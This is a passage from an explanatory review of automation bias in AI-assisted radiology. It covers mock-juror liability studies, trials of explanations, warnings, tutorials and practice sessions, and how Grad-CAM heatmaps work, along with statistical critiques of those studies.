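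Even with good records, one radiologist would see only about five unmarked cancers a year in the example above, too few for a reliable rate. Planted errors would provide more cases. Kupfer and colleagues suggest building errors into a decision aid and pointing them out to users who overlook them. In radiology this would be safe only on test images, because a planted error in a real patient's examination could cause a missed cancer.

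Figures alone may not change behaviour. *Engaging with AI* (2025) measured how often people followed an AI when it was right and when it was wrong, before and after adding a feature to the screen. A display of past performance did not help. Participants became slightly worse at distinguishing good advice from bad, although the change was not statistically significant, and they still tended to follow wrong advice. But a chart on a screen is a poor substitute for showing a radiologist the cancers she has missed, so this result is only limited evidence against Baltzer's proposal.

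### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

Research on liability has mostly studied the people who might judge a radiologist. Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 participants with hypothetical malpractice cases in a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

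The researchers kept the radiologist's error the same and varied what the AI had found. When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the lung case, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

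When participants were told the software's error rate, fewer of them ruled against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. In an interview with AJMC, Bernstein attributed this to people overestimating AI's accuracy. Jurors who think the software is almost never wrong will see little excuse for overruling it, but learning that it often raises false alarms can help them see why a radiologist might dismiss a flag.

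A second experiment from the group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the brain-bleed case again but varied the radiologist's routine. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist ended by wrongly concluding that there was no bleed.

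Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist read once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read twice. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference runs from about 11 to 33 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Penn State describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read once, but 75% is about 40% more than 53%.

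It is less clear why the jurors favored the second routine. It included an opinion formed without the AI, but it also included an extra reading, and jurors may have given the radiologist credit for effort. Separating these explanations would require a version in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag. The result also doesn't show whether the routine protects patients, since in the story the radiologist missed the bleed on both readings. Reader studies, which measure what radiologists find, could test whether an independent first reading prevents errors.

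Participants in these experiments read a written case and answered questions. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together, which could change the percentages. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly by considering what a jury might do. Radiologists who read about such results may also act on them, whether or not the percentages are realistic.

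### Why liability could make radiologists more deferential

It can be in a radiologist's own interest to follow an AI flag that she believes is wrong. Suppose she thinks a flagged scan is normal but sees a 1% chance that she is mistaken. Ordering a further test would cause her 1 unit of trouble, and missing the disease would cause her 80 units of expected legal and professional harm. Her expected harm from overruling the AI is then 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 units, less than the trouble of the test, so she overrules it. If jurors' reaction to the AI's flag raises the harm from a miss to 120 units, her expected harm from overruling becomes 1.2 units, and ordering the test is the safer choice for her, even though the patient is no more likely to be ill.

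Following flags for this reason would increase commission errors. Patients would bear the anxiety and discomfort of the additional tests, as Grayson Baird, a co-author of the *Nature Health* study, points out in the Penn State release. Liability might also contribute to omission errors. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had missed the abnormality too, so a radiologist who fears lawsuits has less reason to worry about an unmarked image than about dismissing a mark.

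No radiologist read an image in either jury experiment, so this is an inference about their behaviour. The closest direct test is Bernstein and colleagues' comparison of kept and deleted AI results, in which a few decisions accounted for the difference.

If the inference is correct, hospitals could reduce the pressure by having radiologists read twice, though Bernstein acknowledges that this takes longer. They could also measure the AI's error rate on their own patients, so that a radiologist's lawyer could present it to a jury. Hospitals could do both without making radiologists less accountable for their mistakes.

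Legal protection for doctors could add to automation bias, depending on how legislators write it. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Such a law would presumably protect a radiologist who followed wrong advice, but it might not protect one who overruled correct advice, as the radiologist in the mock trials did. Following the AI would then become legally safer, while overruling it would remain as risky as before. To avoid this, the law would also have to protect radiologists who had good reasons to disagree with the software but turned out to be wrong.

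## Explanations and warning videos: an experiment with 92 radiologists

Explanations are meant to help radiologists who can't see what a suggestion is based on, and warnings are meant for those who trust the software too much. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested both remedies. It was published a month after the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and Dratsch and Rezazade Mehrizi worked on both studies.

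Researchers recruited 92 radiologists online, about two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. Neither explanations nor warning videos made a statistically significant difference to diagnostic errors. This could mean that the remedies don't work, or that the experiment couldn't detect their effect.

### The sham AI and its explanations

All the radiologists saw the same 15 mammograms in the same order and gave each breast a BI-RADS category, which made 30 decisions per person and 2,760 in total. A sham AI suggested a category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low. Six of these were off by one category, and the other two were off by two. Radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestions, so the researchers could record who looked and when.

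Study 1 randomly assigned radiologists to three groups. The first received only the AI's suggestions. The second could also open a heatmap that coloured suspicious areas red and harmless ones green. The third had the heatmap and "case attributes", a bar chart showing how far features such as a mass's shape or the patient's age had supposedly pushed the AI towards a benign or malignant finding.

In Study 2, all four groups had the heatmap and the case attributes. Three groups first watched a video in which experts on medical AI described its benefits, its pitfalls or both, and the fourth watched no video.

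The researchers had reasons to expect either remedy to backfire. An elaborate explanation can make a wrong suggestion look sound, and busy radiologists may use it only to justify what they already think. A negative video could teach them to reject good advice along with bad. Some scholars had therefore proposed that a mixed attitude would work best.

### Little difference between the groups

Radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, no group worked without AI, so this 50-percentage-point gap does not measure the size of the automation bias. The direction of the errors is better evidence that the suggestions influenced radiologists. With one exception, when the AI rated a breast too high or too low, radiologists tended to err in the same direction.

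Over all 30 decisions, the radiologists were right 64% of the time and the sham AI 73%. Anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored higher than the average participant, so a remedy that made people ignore the AI could easily have lowered their scores.

For each study, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues compare the groups in one sentence, which reports no significant difference. The main text gives no group sizes, p-values or confidence intervals for these comparisons. It also gives no power calculation, which would estimate the chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

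### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

Ninety-two people in seven groups make about 13 per group. Each person received eight wrong suggestions, so chance alone would give individual accuracy on them a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Radiologists also differ in skill, so suppose the true figure was 20. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then

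20 × √(2/13) ≈ 7.8 points,

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 16 points either side of the observed difference. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a remedy would have to improve accuracy on wrong suggestions by about 23 points, from 28% to 51%. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the box appeared to reduce missed cancers by 12 points. An effect of that size would have had about a one in three chance of reaching significance here.

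Combining groups would help only a little. Six of the seven groups had the heatmap, so only about 13 people worked without it. Comparing them with everyone else would narrow the margin to about 12 points and also mix in any effects of the videos.

### Errors that cancel out

These calculations assume that the researchers compared accuracy only on images with wrong suggestions, but they seem to have compared errors on all the images, which makes a useful remedy harder to detect. If a remedy raised accuracy on images with wrong suggestions by 10 points and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would rise by only 2.7 points (10 × 8/30), because 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. If the remedy also made radiologists slightly more suspicious of right suggestions, and accuracy on those images fell from 78% to 74.4%, overall accuracy would be almost unchanged.

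Other experiments have found such opposing effects. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. An overall improvement can also be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when people received explanations and separate advice based on each type of data, but they had followed the AI more often without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

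The measure of error may have hidden even more. In a table comparing radiologists with more and less experience of AI, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues give average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 categories. More than a third of all decisions were off by at least one category, so the averages can be this small only if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. The AI's own errors add up to five categories too high and five too low, so they cancel out exactly. On this measure, a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have an average error of zero, the same as one who got everything right. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues do not specify whether they used the same average to compare the remedies. If they did, even a remedy that eliminated automation bias might have shown no effect.

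The study provides some evidence on wrong suggestions alone. The researchers traced how radiologists reached their decisions and found that ratings that were too low most often came from opening a suggestion that was too low and following it. This happened fairly evenly across the seven groups, which gives the null result a little support. But the article gives no figures for each group, and the researchers acknowledge that the uneven mix of right and wrong suggestions limited their analysis within groups.

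### Did the radiologists receive the remedies?

When a heatmap was available, the radiologists opened it in 83% of cases and kept it open for 13% of the examination time, or about ten seconds per mammogram. They opened the case attributes for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. Even if reading the attributes improved accuracy by 20 points, the average improvement would be under 2 points. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether reading such a chart helps, but it suggests that radiologists won't read one they have to find by moving the mouse over a box near the "submit" button.

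A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, marking the area most likely to look diseased, and also made up the scores for the case attributes. No AI produced the suggestions, so the explanations could not reveal any AI's reasoning. A real heatmap might expose a mistake by highlighting a skin fold or a label, but a drawing of the most suspicious tissue is unlikely to do that and could make an overly high suggestion more convincing.

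In 52% of examinations, the radiologists unexpectedly opened the heatmap before the AI's suggestion. This was the most common sequence, and it meant the heatmap acted as a hint about where to look, since there was no suggestion yet to explain. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports mixed evidence from other experiments on heatmaps. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a study of X-rays in which physicians tended to rely too much on AI that pointed to a specific area.

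The videos were about medical AI in general, and a radiologist who knows that AI can fail still doesn't know which of 30 suggestions to doubt. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* examines a different remedy, a tutorial on one AI system.

The researchers thought the videos might have affected some of the ways radiologists reached decisions. Of the correct decisions that radiologists made without opening the AI's suggestion, only 1% came from the group that watched the positive video, and 25% came from the group that watched the mixed video. But there were only about 265 such decisions, and a radiologist who never opened a suggestion would have made about 18 of them. Four such radiologists could therefore account for the mixed group's whole share.

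Most participants (71%) had never used AI or computer-aided detection, and more than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week. They used their own computers, whose screens may not have shown fine details such as tiny calcium deposits. People in this position have good reason to rely on advice. Radiologists who have spent a year seeing a product make mistakes might benefit more from a heatmap or a warning, or they might have stopped paying attention to either.

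### What would show that a remedy fails

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues conclude that explanations and videos have a "limited effect" on the influence of AI suggestions. In a VU Amsterdam press release, *AI better to be good!* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi called for people to be more critical and "less wishful" about such measures. His caution is justified, because the experiment gives hospitals no reason to believe that a heatmap or a video will protect patients. But concluding that the effect is limited requires estimating it, which the article does not do.

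Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains why a non-significant result cannot show that a remedy has no effect. A high p-value shows only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect, and they might be equally unsurprising if the remedy worked fairly well.

To show that a remedy fails, researchers must choose the smallest worthwhile effect in advance and then rule it out. Halsey describes doing this with equivalence testing, usually by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval is too close to zero to matter. Suppose a hospital would adopt heatmaps only if they improved accuracy by at least 10 points when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Neither a 90% interval from −4 to +6 nor one from −4 to +20 would be statistically significant, because both include zero. But the first would show that heatmaps aren't worth adopting, while the second would leave the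 question open.

With 13 people per group and the standard deviation assumed above, the 90% interval for the difference between two groups extends about 13 points in each direction. Even if two groups had scored the same on the wrong suggestions, the interval would still have included a 10-point improvement. The experiment was therefore too small to show that a remedy worked unless its effect was very large, or to show that a remedy failed unless it appeared to do harm.

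Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues call their experiment a pilot study. A pilot trial is supposed to find out whether a larger trial is practical. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016), whose *CONSORT 2010 statement* sets out reporting guidelines for randomised pilot trials, advise against using such trials to test whether a treatment works, because they are usually too small. The radiologists' experiment did produce useful information for planning a larger trial, above all that hardly anyone opened the case attributes.

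### Written warnings in three larger experiments

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on larger groups and separately reported the errors participants made when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The participants, students and online volunteers, imagined they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A sham AI gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same 60/40 mix of colours.

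In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the ten pictures that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (64 warned, 59 not) | 13% | 29% | – |
| 2 (100 warned, 98 not) | 17% | 29.5% | – |
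| 3 (81 warned, 84 not, 78 without AI) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Automation bias can be calculated only for the third experiment, because the others did not include unaided participants. The bias was 31 percentage points without the warning and 28 with it.

The second and third experiments used the same warning, which may have had the same modest effect in both. The reductions were 12.5 and 3 points, but their 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, overlap a great deal. The interval for the second experiment runs from a reduction of about 3 points to one of 22, and the interval for the third runs from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of 9. An average weighted by precision gives a reduction of about 9 points, with an interval from 1 to 16.

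Vicente and Matute also recommend telling users an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Another group in their first experiment read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and misclassified 20% of the pictures on which the AI was wrong. Late in the AI-assisted phase, the group told about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the group told nothing (p = 0.02), while the group told about the 80% accuracy did not (p = 0.26). The researchers take this as evidence that the wording matters, but when they compared the two wordings directly, they found no significant difference (p = 0.997). The wording may still matter, but showing that it does would take a significant difference between the two wordings, not just a significant result for one of them.

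The warnings did not noticeably reduce accuracy when the AI was right. In the first experiment, people made almost no errors on most of those pictures, whether or not they had read a warning. This is less reassuring than it sounds because anyone who doubted the advice could check it by looking at which colour was in the majority, just as the students in Skitka's simulator could check the gauges.

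## Training radiologists before they use the AI

A course can teach much more than a warning that takes a minute to read, but hospitals use "training" to mean several activities that should affect radiologists differently.

General AI education covers how software learns from past images, why it makes mistakes and what automation bias is. It should lead radiologists to check all of the software's output more carefully or trust all of it a little less.

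More specific training teaches radiologists the weaknesses of one system. A radiologist might learn that her hospital's software often misses lung nodules against blood vessels. She should then search those places more carefully and read the rest of the scan as before. If the training works, she should make fewer errors on the kinds of case it described and about as many as before on others.

In practice sessions, a radiologist reads test cases, some of which the AI gets wrong, and a teacher then tells her which of the AI's errors she accepted. Practice should change her habits as well as her knowledge, for example by getting her to search an image properly before signing it off, even when the AI has marked nothing on it.

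Knowing where an AI system fails can save a radiologist time. Suppose she reads 5,000 mammograms a year and the AI leaves 4,500 of them unmarked. If a general course persuades her to spend ten more seconds on each unmarked mammogram, she will need an extra 12.5 hours a year. If she knows that most of the AI's misses occur in very dense breasts, and a quarter of the unmarked mammograms show such breasts, she can spend the extra ten seconds on only those, which adds about three hours a year.

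### A tutorial on lung nodule software

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), Lotte Ewals and colleagues tested instruction on software that finds lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are malignant. They recruited 20 doctors from seven Dutch hospitals, nearly all of them radiologists or radiology residents, and gave every doctor a tutorial with three example scans. The scans showed obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules that the software had missed.

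Half of the doctors took an informative version, which explained these points step by step. The other half took a reflective version, which also asked them four questions about what the software could do and gave them feedback on their answers. Each half contained two groups of five doctors. One group later saw only the software's estimates, while the other also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and margins.

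Each doctor then read seven CT scans. They recorded how many nodules they saw, how likely the patient was to have cancer and what follow-up they advised. After that they saw the AI's output and could revise their answers.

The tutorials raised the doctors' average score on an 11-question quiz about the software's abilities and limits from 5.7 to 8.6, with no significant difference between the two versions of the tutorial. Scores did not change significantly after the doctors had used the software on the seven scans, which suggests that brief use teaches doctors less about the software than instruction does.

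After seeing the AI's output, the doctors changed the number of nodules in 27 of the 140 assessments, the probability of cancer in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. These numbers did not differ significantly between the two tutorials either. Because every doctor received a tutorial, the experiment could not test whether learning about a system changes behaviour compared with no teaching.

The study was also small, with 70 assessments in each tutorial group. Doctors changed the number of nodules in only 19% of assessments. After allowing for each doctor making seven assessments, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in this rate between the tutorials would extend about 14 percentage points either side of the observed difference. The study could therefore easily have missed one tutorial halving the rate.

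A larger study could still have missed a benefit, because opposing effects can cancel out in a count of changes, as they can in an overall error rate. Suppose untrained readers accept 10 right suggestions and 6 wrong ones, while trained readers accept 14 right and 2 wrong. Both groups make 16 changes, but the AI causes a third as many errors in the trained group. Ewals and colleagues predicted that the reflective tutorial would make doctors use the recommendations more often, but even a significant increase would not have shown that the tutorial reduced automation bias.

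A secondary analysis checked whether the changes to follow-up advice were correct. Doctors gave the right advice in 94 assessments before they saw the AI and in 100 afterwards. Of the 12 changes, seven corrected wrong advice, three brought wrong advice closer to the right answer, one moved it further away, and one replaced right advice with wrong advice. The 20 doctors made only two harmful changes, so a better tutorial could have prevented very little harm.

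This is partly because all seven scans came from patients with cancer, so the AI could seldom do harm by making a doctor more worried. The doctors had also recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's.

Some doctors noticed that the software gave similar-looking nodules different probabilities of cancer. Trust in the software fell significantly among those who saw the nodules' features, but not among the others. A tutorial could point out such an inconsistency in advance. The doctors also asked for more information about the data used to train and test the software.

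### Telling people about automation bias

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested whether two people would catch more of a machine's mistakes than one, and whether teaching them about automation bias would help. The participants were students, although later papers sometimes call them crews. According to Skitka's report to NASA, 48 of the 144 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on the flight task with the joystick and gauges. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped to watch the instruments and did multiplication problems.

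The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told one group that they could check its instructions against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they must. A third group also had to check, but first the researchers told them that people rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid both. Half of the students in every group saw the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions.

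Students who had learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could check. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person made a significant difference.

The most useful comparison is with the students who had to check, because both groups had that instruction and only one had the lesson on automation bias. Skitka reports that the lesson led to fewer commission errors than either of the other instructions, but the published averages and standard deviations support this less firmly. If each type of instruction went to 32 crews (counting a student working alone as a crew of one), crews given the lesson made an average of 1.25 fewer errors than those for whom checking was optional (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1), and 0.72 fewer than those only required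 to check (about −0.2 to 1.7). The lesson and the duty to check together probably reduced errors, but how much the lesson added is uncertain.

The students also missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and none of the measures changed this number significantly, possibly because a wrong instruction on the screen can remind people of the lesson, but a missed event gives them no reminder. An unmarked mammogram gives a radiologist no reminder either. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, all of the measured automation bias consisted of omission errors, so a lecture with the same effects as Skitka's would not reduce it.

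Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias. The requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. Even when it does, radiologists who are fully aware of automation bias could still miss cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who learned that the dashboard could make mistakes examined applicants' details more thoroughly than the control group and rated their own decisions more highly. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but conscientious people might do both without any instruction.

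### Practising with an aid that fails

Psychologists in Berlin compared warnings with practice by having engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The students could check the aid at any time by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), analysed results from 23 students. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. For about half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had found.

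In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. The groups were very small, as the percentages match 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. Even so, if practice had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The students who had practised with misses had also checked more while the aid was silent, making 19 clicks a minute against 14.

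The practised students no longer had an advantage when the aid missed the thirteenth fault, which 22% of the warned students and 18% of the practised students also failed to notice. Presumably the warned students had learned from the aid's first miss. A radiologist may not get that lesson for a year or more, so practice before using the AI could be more valuable in radiology than in the simulator, where students learned the same thing from the first real failure within the hour.

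The benefit did not extend to wrong advice. On the fourteenth fault the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, showed the opposite pattern. Students who met false diagnoses in practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not check more when the aid was silent.

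People seem to learn to distrust the function they have seen fail. If radiologists learn the same way, a course built around false alarms would do little to prevent missed cancers. A practice set would need both false alarms and cancers that the AI left unmarked, with enough missed cancers that radiologists get into the habit of searching unmarked images.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how long a single failure of the aid protects people. They trained 88 students on the same simulator, again with a warning to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the test session was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before making the error the researchers were studying.

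Nine of the 44 students who had experienced no earlier failure acted on the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one (5%, p < 0.03). The students with an early failure checked 97% of the relevant readings over the two-hour sessions, compared with 92% for the others. The effect lasted at least two hours, although both errors in the early-failure group came after 20 correct diagnoses and none came after 5. Radiologists would need the effect to last for months, during which the AI would be right nearly every time.

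More checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who acted on the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. When the experimenter questioned them, four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without taking them in. The same may be true of radiologists who look at a tumour but dismiss it.

After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid also fell sharply. It recovered slowly and never reached the level of students who had seen no early failure. Lower trust may be reasonable when the aid really does fail, but a practice set full of AI errors could lead radiologists to distrust a good product and reject its correct advice. Teachers could reduce this risk by telling them how often the AI errs in ordinary use and that the practice set contains far more errors.

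*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review Manzey co-wrote, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Some students in his experiments still made the errors after practice, which is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". But a remedy that reduced omission errors from 80% to 18% would be worth having, even if it was far less effective on mammograms than on gauges.

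### Experience is not the same as instruction

A study of residents published in October 2026 shows why senior readers' resistance to wrong advice is weak evidence that training works. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Ten residents were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a breast imaging rotation.

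Each case had two versions, one with a right estimate and one with a wrong one, and each resident saw one at random. The table shows how often the residents chose the right BI-RADS group (benign, intermediate or malignant) and the right next step for the patient.

| Residents | Decision | Right estimate | Wrong estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | BI-RADS group | 57.3% | 38.7% | 18.7 points |
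| Early-stage | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 points |
| Advanced | BI-RADS group | 88.0% | 85.3% | 2.7 points |
| Advanced | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 points |

Unlike in the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the same cases appeared with both right and wrong advice, so case difficulty cannot explain the differences. But there was again no unaided control, so the differences don't measure the size of the automation bias. Automation bias would account for 14.7 of the 32 points if early-stage residents would have chosen the right next step 60% of the time on their own, and for 24.7 if they would have done so 70% of the time.

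Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that "training level" was the only significant predictor of automation bias, and that advanced residents had about 91% lower odds of it. Training level covered both years of residency and the breast rotation. The two coincided in every participant, so the study can't separate the effect of the rotation from that of general experience. The study also didn't test any instruction about AI, so it provides no evidence for or against a course on it.

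Knowledge of breast imaging seems a likely explanation, since someone who doesn't know what a described mass implies has little basis for overruling a computer. Even when the computer's estimate was right, early-stage residents put malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for advanced residents. The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave a median rating of 5 to right estimates and 1 to wrong ones, while early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3.

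When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents still chose the right BI-RADS category, they chose a next step that matched the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues say these residents changed their plans to fit the AI. But the residents answered each case only once, so there was no earlier plan to compare, and some may have chosen the wrong next step for reasons unrelated to the AI.

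The cases were also written descriptions, so readers did not have to search for a mass themselves. The study therefore could not detect omission errors in which a radiologist fails to find a tumour. Advanced residents might have a smaller advantage on real images, where they too can overlook abnormalities.

A teaching hospital could separate these influences fairly easily. Residents in the same year usually do their breast rotation at different times, so researchers could compare those who have finished it with those who haven't. Within each group, they could randomly assign half the residents to a session on the AI's errors. If the session helped only those who had finished the rotation, hospitals should teach breast imaging first and the AI's weaknesses afterwards.

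### What teachers of radiology propose

The test of warning videos by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues appears to be the only published trial that randomly assigned radiologists to training or no training and then compared their responses to wrong AI advice. Teachers are designing courses despite the limited evidence, and parts of their proposals resemble the simulator experiments. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, September 2026) argues that a single lecture on how an algorithm works is not enough, and that trainees should encounter AI failures and discuss cases that the AI got wrong.

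Wu also warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees who always have AI never learn to interpret difficult images themselves. If knowledge of breast imaging protected the advanced residents, then residents who rely on AI from their first year could reach their fifth without the knowledge they need to overrule it. Wu therefore recommends that trainees read some images without AI, and she calls for research on how AI affects their accuracy and independence.

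Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, lists nine skills to teach. Several are about AI in general, such as understanding that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Others would help radiologists learn about their own hospital's system. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he suggests that they write a one-line note whenever they and the AI disagree. After a year, he argues, these notes would show where the AI fails in that department.

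Such notes would be good material for a course on false alarms, since a radiologist who dismisses a false alarm has disagreed with the AI. But they would contain almost none of the omission errors, because when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked and the radiologist misses it too, the two agree and nobody writes a note. To find those cases, the department would have to wait for the cancers to appear and then look up what the AI had shown on the earlier images. Those images, mixed with ordinary ones, would make the most useful practice set.

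## Heatmaps and confidence scores: do they expose wrong advice?

After a course, a radiologist still has to recall her training when the AI makes a mistake. A heatmap or confidence score appears next to the AI's advice, so it could warn her about the image she is reading. This would work only if the display looked different when the AI was wrong and radiologists noticed the difference.

### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

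Researchers who add heatmaps to mammography software mostly use Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) or a variant of it. The method works with a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last of these layers reduces the mammogram to a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern, such as a spiky edge, appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

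1. Choose an answer, such as "malignant", and calculate how much its score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. The average change over a grid is that grid's weight.
2. At each position, multiply every grid's value by its weight and add up the results.
3. Replace negative totals with zero, enlarge the result to the size of the mammogram and colour it.

The heat at position (i, j) for answer c is therefore

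H(i, j) = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j)),

where Aₖ is the k-th grid and wₖ its weight for that answer. Take a network with just two grids, one for spiky edges (weight 2) and one for fatty tissue (weight −1). A spot with values of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 and appears red. A spot with values of 0.1 and 0.8 gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so it stays uncoloured.

A heatmap can reveal an AI's mistake if it highlights something clearly irrelevant, such as a surgical clip. But many false alarms arise because healthy tissue resembles a tumour, and the heatmap will then highlight that tissue. Pesapane points out in his column on teaching residents that a heatmap shows which area influenced the AI but not why, and can make an error more convincing.

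A heatmap that highlights the wrong area is also weak evidence that the AI is wrong. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, describe a benchmark in which Cerekci and colleagues compared heatmaps with boxes radiologists had drawn around lesions. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the box only 41% of the time, and two variants did worse, at 30% and 35%. The scores were almost the same for the cancers that the network had correctly identified.

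Suppose an AI correctly flags 80 cancers and wrongly flags 20 healthy women. If a radiologist dismissed every flag whose hottest point was not on a lesion, she would dismiss all 20 false alarms but also about 47 of the 80 cancers, because the hottest point misses the lesion in 59% of them. Radiologists can also see the tumours for themselves, so none would follow this rule blindly. But the more a radiologist treats a misplaced hot spot as a sign of error, the more correct advice she will reject. Methods designed for particular mammography tasks have scored higher, at 56% and 64% in one study, but on different images.

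The coarse grids are part of the difficulty. If 16 cells span the length of a 24 cm mammogram, each is 1.5 cm long, while the calcium deposits that can indicate early cancer are often smaller than a millimetre. Some cancers distort the surrounding tissue without forming a distinct lump, so even a perfect method would have no single spot to highlight.

Heatmaps seem least suited to preventing omission errors. When a network misses a cancer, the patterns it associates with malignancy were probably weak there, so the heatmap for "malignant" is likely to be faint over the tumour. The radiologist then gets the same false reassurance that an unmarked image would give.

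### An experiment in which heatmaps halved the errors

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from a single-centre experiment published in *European Radiology* in 2026. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, each radiologist read the set three times, at least a month apart, first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI plus Grad-CAM heatmaps.

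The AI recommended a category on a scale like BI-RADS. For 60 of the 200 mammograms (30%), the researchers shifted that category by one without telling the radiologists. The radiologists either saw the AI's category before forming an opinion (AI-first reading) or recorded an opinion first and could revise it after seeing the category (AI-second reading). Each session included 180 readings of altered cases in each order.

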